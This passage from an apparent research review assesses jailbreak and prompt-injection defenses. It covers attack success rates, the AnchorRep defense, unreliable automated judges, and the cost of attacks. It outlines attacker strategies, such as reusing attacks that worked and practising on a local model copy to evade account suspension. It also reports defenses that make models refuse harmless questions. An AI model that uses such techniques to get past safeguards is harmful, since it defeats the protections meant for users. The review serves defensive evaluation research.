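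In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and still rising.

The choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. The same three models also served as attackers, and Opus won 53 of its 315 contests while GPT-5.4 won 17. A study that used only GPT-5.4 to attack would have made all three models look much safer. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, but they also had three times as many contests.

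What attackers gain from seeing the model's replies is less clear. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker with a record of its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one without that record succeeded in none. But Bayoumi and colleagues found that hiding the replies made little difference. Their attacker beat an undefended model on 72 of 100 requests when it could read the replies and on 70 when it couldn't.

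These results may be compatible. Bayoumi and colleagues still told the attacker that each attempt had failed, and the attacker could apparently see its earlier prompts, so it could avoid repeating them. In Jain and colleagues' test, the attacker without a record couldn't do that. If this explanation is right, shorter and less informative refusals won't slow attackers down much.

### Two pictures of AnchorRep

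A defense can look nearly perfect or quite weak depending on where the attacks come from. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried to stop attacks prepared on one model and then used on another. They suspected that such attacks transfer because models represent harmful requests in similar ways, so AnchorRep trains a model to arrange its activations for harmful requests differently from a second, "anchor" model. It needs only 30 harmful requests and no examples of attacks.

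The table compares suffixes from a range of open models with attacks aimed directly at the model under test.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, no defense | Mistral 7B, AnchorRep | Vicuna 7B, no defense | Vicuna 7B, AnchorRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes from a range of models | 36.0% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Suffixes optimized on the target | 76% | 40% | 86% | 54% |
| PAIR | 76% | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 2% | 48% | 10% |
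| TAP | 58% | 58% | 70% | 56% |
| Changes to embeddings | 82% | 40% | 94% | 88% |

In the first row, AnchorRep appears to solve the problem on Mistral. On Vicuna and the three other models, fewer than 3% of the transferred suffixes worked even without the defense, so it had little to prevent. But suffixes optimized on the defended Vicuna succeeded 54% of the time, even though none of the transferred ones worked on it.

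Wertheizer and colleagues describe the direct attacks as white-box, but PAIR and TAP need only the target's replies. PAIR was the most successful attack on the defended Mistral. An attacker who could query the defended model could therefore do much better than the first row suggests without having its weights.

Testing a defense against only one kind of attack can be misleading. AnchorRep would have seemed to protect Mistral almost completely if it had been tested only against AutoDAN, and to do nothing if it had been tested only against TAP.

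### What counts as a success

Success rates also depend on the automated judge that counts the successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' labels with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job found 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models flagged fewer harmless replies but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If 100 replies were harmful, the classifier would count about 117 successes, while the least sensitive chat model would count fewer than 10.

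If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate ≈ reported rate × precision / recall

The judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Both can change with the attack and the defense, so figures measured on ordinary replies may not apply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automated judges against more than 6,600 human labels on replies produced by attacks, and found that the judges did little better than chance. People labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so this result covers the difficult cases and leaves out the many obvious refusals.

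The judge's errors can still change which attack looks best. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for precision. We'd expect this because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it will report at least one success on about 86% of requests after 2,000 attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

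A defense can also make the automated judge less accurate. AnchorRep sometimes makes a model produce fluent but useless answers, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading device. On Llama 3 8B, the automated judge scored transferred attacks as succeeding slightly more often with AnchorRep (2.9%) than without it (2.5%). Manual checks of the replies put the rates at 0.4% with the defense and 1.5% without it.

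Even with exact rules, the number of successful attacks depends on which rule is used. Jain and colleagues used code to check for forbidden actions and leaked text, and counted 108 successful attacks in 945 contests. With a broader rule that searched the whole reply for protected text, the count was 152. In one scenario about a confidential vendor assessment, it rose from 0 to 24 of 45. In some of the additional cases, the reply only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

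Researchers can also give a defense an unfair advantage. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit was significant in three of four tests or in none, depending only on the text the researchers put into one of its internal inputs. A stronger attack wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem was what the defense could read during scoring.

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to work for an attacker who keeps trying. In the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

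Per-attempt success rates from a contest are also unreliable for comparing defenses. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that can only block text shouldn't make injections work better. The difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how many attempts they made after finding something that worked, since the contest offered prizes for shortening a successful prompt.

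### The refusals behind a low success rate

Bayoumi and colleagues measured both how often attacks succeeded and how often the model refused harmless questions that sound risky. They tested a reminder to behave safely, Spotlighting, and a layered defense that combines the two and then has the model review its own reply in a fresh context. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

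| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Qwen2.5 7B, harmless refused | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

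On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting did about equally well against fixed attacks, but an attacker with ten attempts beat Spotlighting nearly twice as often as the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can talk a model out of treating text as data more easily than out of a safety obligation. But the reminder also made Llama refuse many more harmless questions, so it may just have made the model more cautious. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the defenses at the same rate of refusing harmless questions.

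Bayoumi and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' four shield prompts, but only against fixed jailbreaks. On Qwen, three of the four gave no protection, and the ignore shield reduced the jailbreak success rate from 34.0% to 24.0%. On Llama, all four reduced it, from 21.7% to between 12.3% and 16.3%, but the plain reminder reduced it more than any of them. This is weak evidence against the shields, because the shields work by restoring the user's instruction, and in a jailbreak the user's instruction is the attack.

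### Who benefits when attacks cost more

Many of these defenses fail against a determined attacker but make the attacker work harder. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense someone can break with a day of computing on a cluster doesn't provide security in the cryptographer's sense. That is a good reason not to call such a defense secure, but it may still be worth having for the extra work it forces on attackers.

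If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker will spend c/p on average to succeed once. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and a defense cuts p from 10% to 1%. The average cost rises from $1 to $10, which would deter someone who expects to make $5 from a single victim, but not someone who can reuse the text that worked on a thousand victims, at a cent each.

Attackers can often reuse a successful attack against the same model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67.2% of trials succeeded again on the same model, compared with 11.8% on other models. Bayoumi and colleagues similarly found that only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also beat Llama with the same defense. So making attacks harder to find protects people least when they all use the same model with the same defense.

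Forcing an attacker to make more queries helps more when the service can detect failed attempts. Suppose each query in the search by Nasr and colleagues had carried a 5% risk that the service would suspend the attacker's account. A typical successful search needed 14 queries against plain Llama 3.3 70B, and the attacker's chance of completing them without suspension would be 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. For the 37 queries needed against Meta-SecAlign, the chance would be about 15%. A defense that the search nearly always beat in the end could therefore still stop many attackers, unless they use many accounts or practice on their own copy of the model.

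A service can also connect an attacker's attempts by letting the defending model remember earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues did this, the attacker succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, down from 31.

None of this helps much with a model that people can download, since nobody is counting their attempts. It also helps little when a single successful attack would do irreversible harm.

### An experiment that would isolate inheritance

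To find out whether a defense is fragile because it was built from an attack technique, researchers need to compare pairs of defenses that differ in origin but are otherwise as similar as possible.

| Built from an attack | Ordinary counterpart | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fake completion, then the user's instruction | Plain reminder, then the user's instruction | Length and position in the prompt |
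| String optimized to cause refusal | Handwritten safety reminder | Length and position in the prompt |
| Training on generated attacks | Training on ordinary refusals | Number of examples and amount of computation |

Steering is harder to pair with an ordinary defense, because there is no obvious ordinary way to push activations toward refusal. Testing a random vector of the same size would at least show how much of the protection comes from disrupting the model.

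For each pair, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Adjust both defenses until the model refuses the same share of harmless requests and completes the same share of ordinary tasks.
2. Attack both, and the undefended model, with several kinds of attack, using the same access and number of queries.
3. Tell half of the attackers exactly how the defense works, including any attack it came from, and tell the other half nothing.
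4. Have people who don't know which defense was in place check the reported successes.

The main measure would be how much more the information helps against the attack-derived defense:

D = (informed − uninformed, attack-derived) − (informed − uninformed, ordinary)

Suppose informing the attacker raises success from 5% to 30% against the attack-derived defense and from 40% to 50% against the ordinary one. D is then 15 percentage points, so static tests overstated the robustness of the attack-derived defense by more. The attack-derived defense is still the better choice, because informed attackers beat it less often. Showing inherited fragility would require both a positive D and a higher success rate for informed attackers against the attack-derived defense than against the ordinary one.

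With 400 requests in each of the four groups, such an experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a D of 14 points at the usual 5% significance level. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, testing one pair of defenses on one small model would take about 107 hours for each kind of attack.
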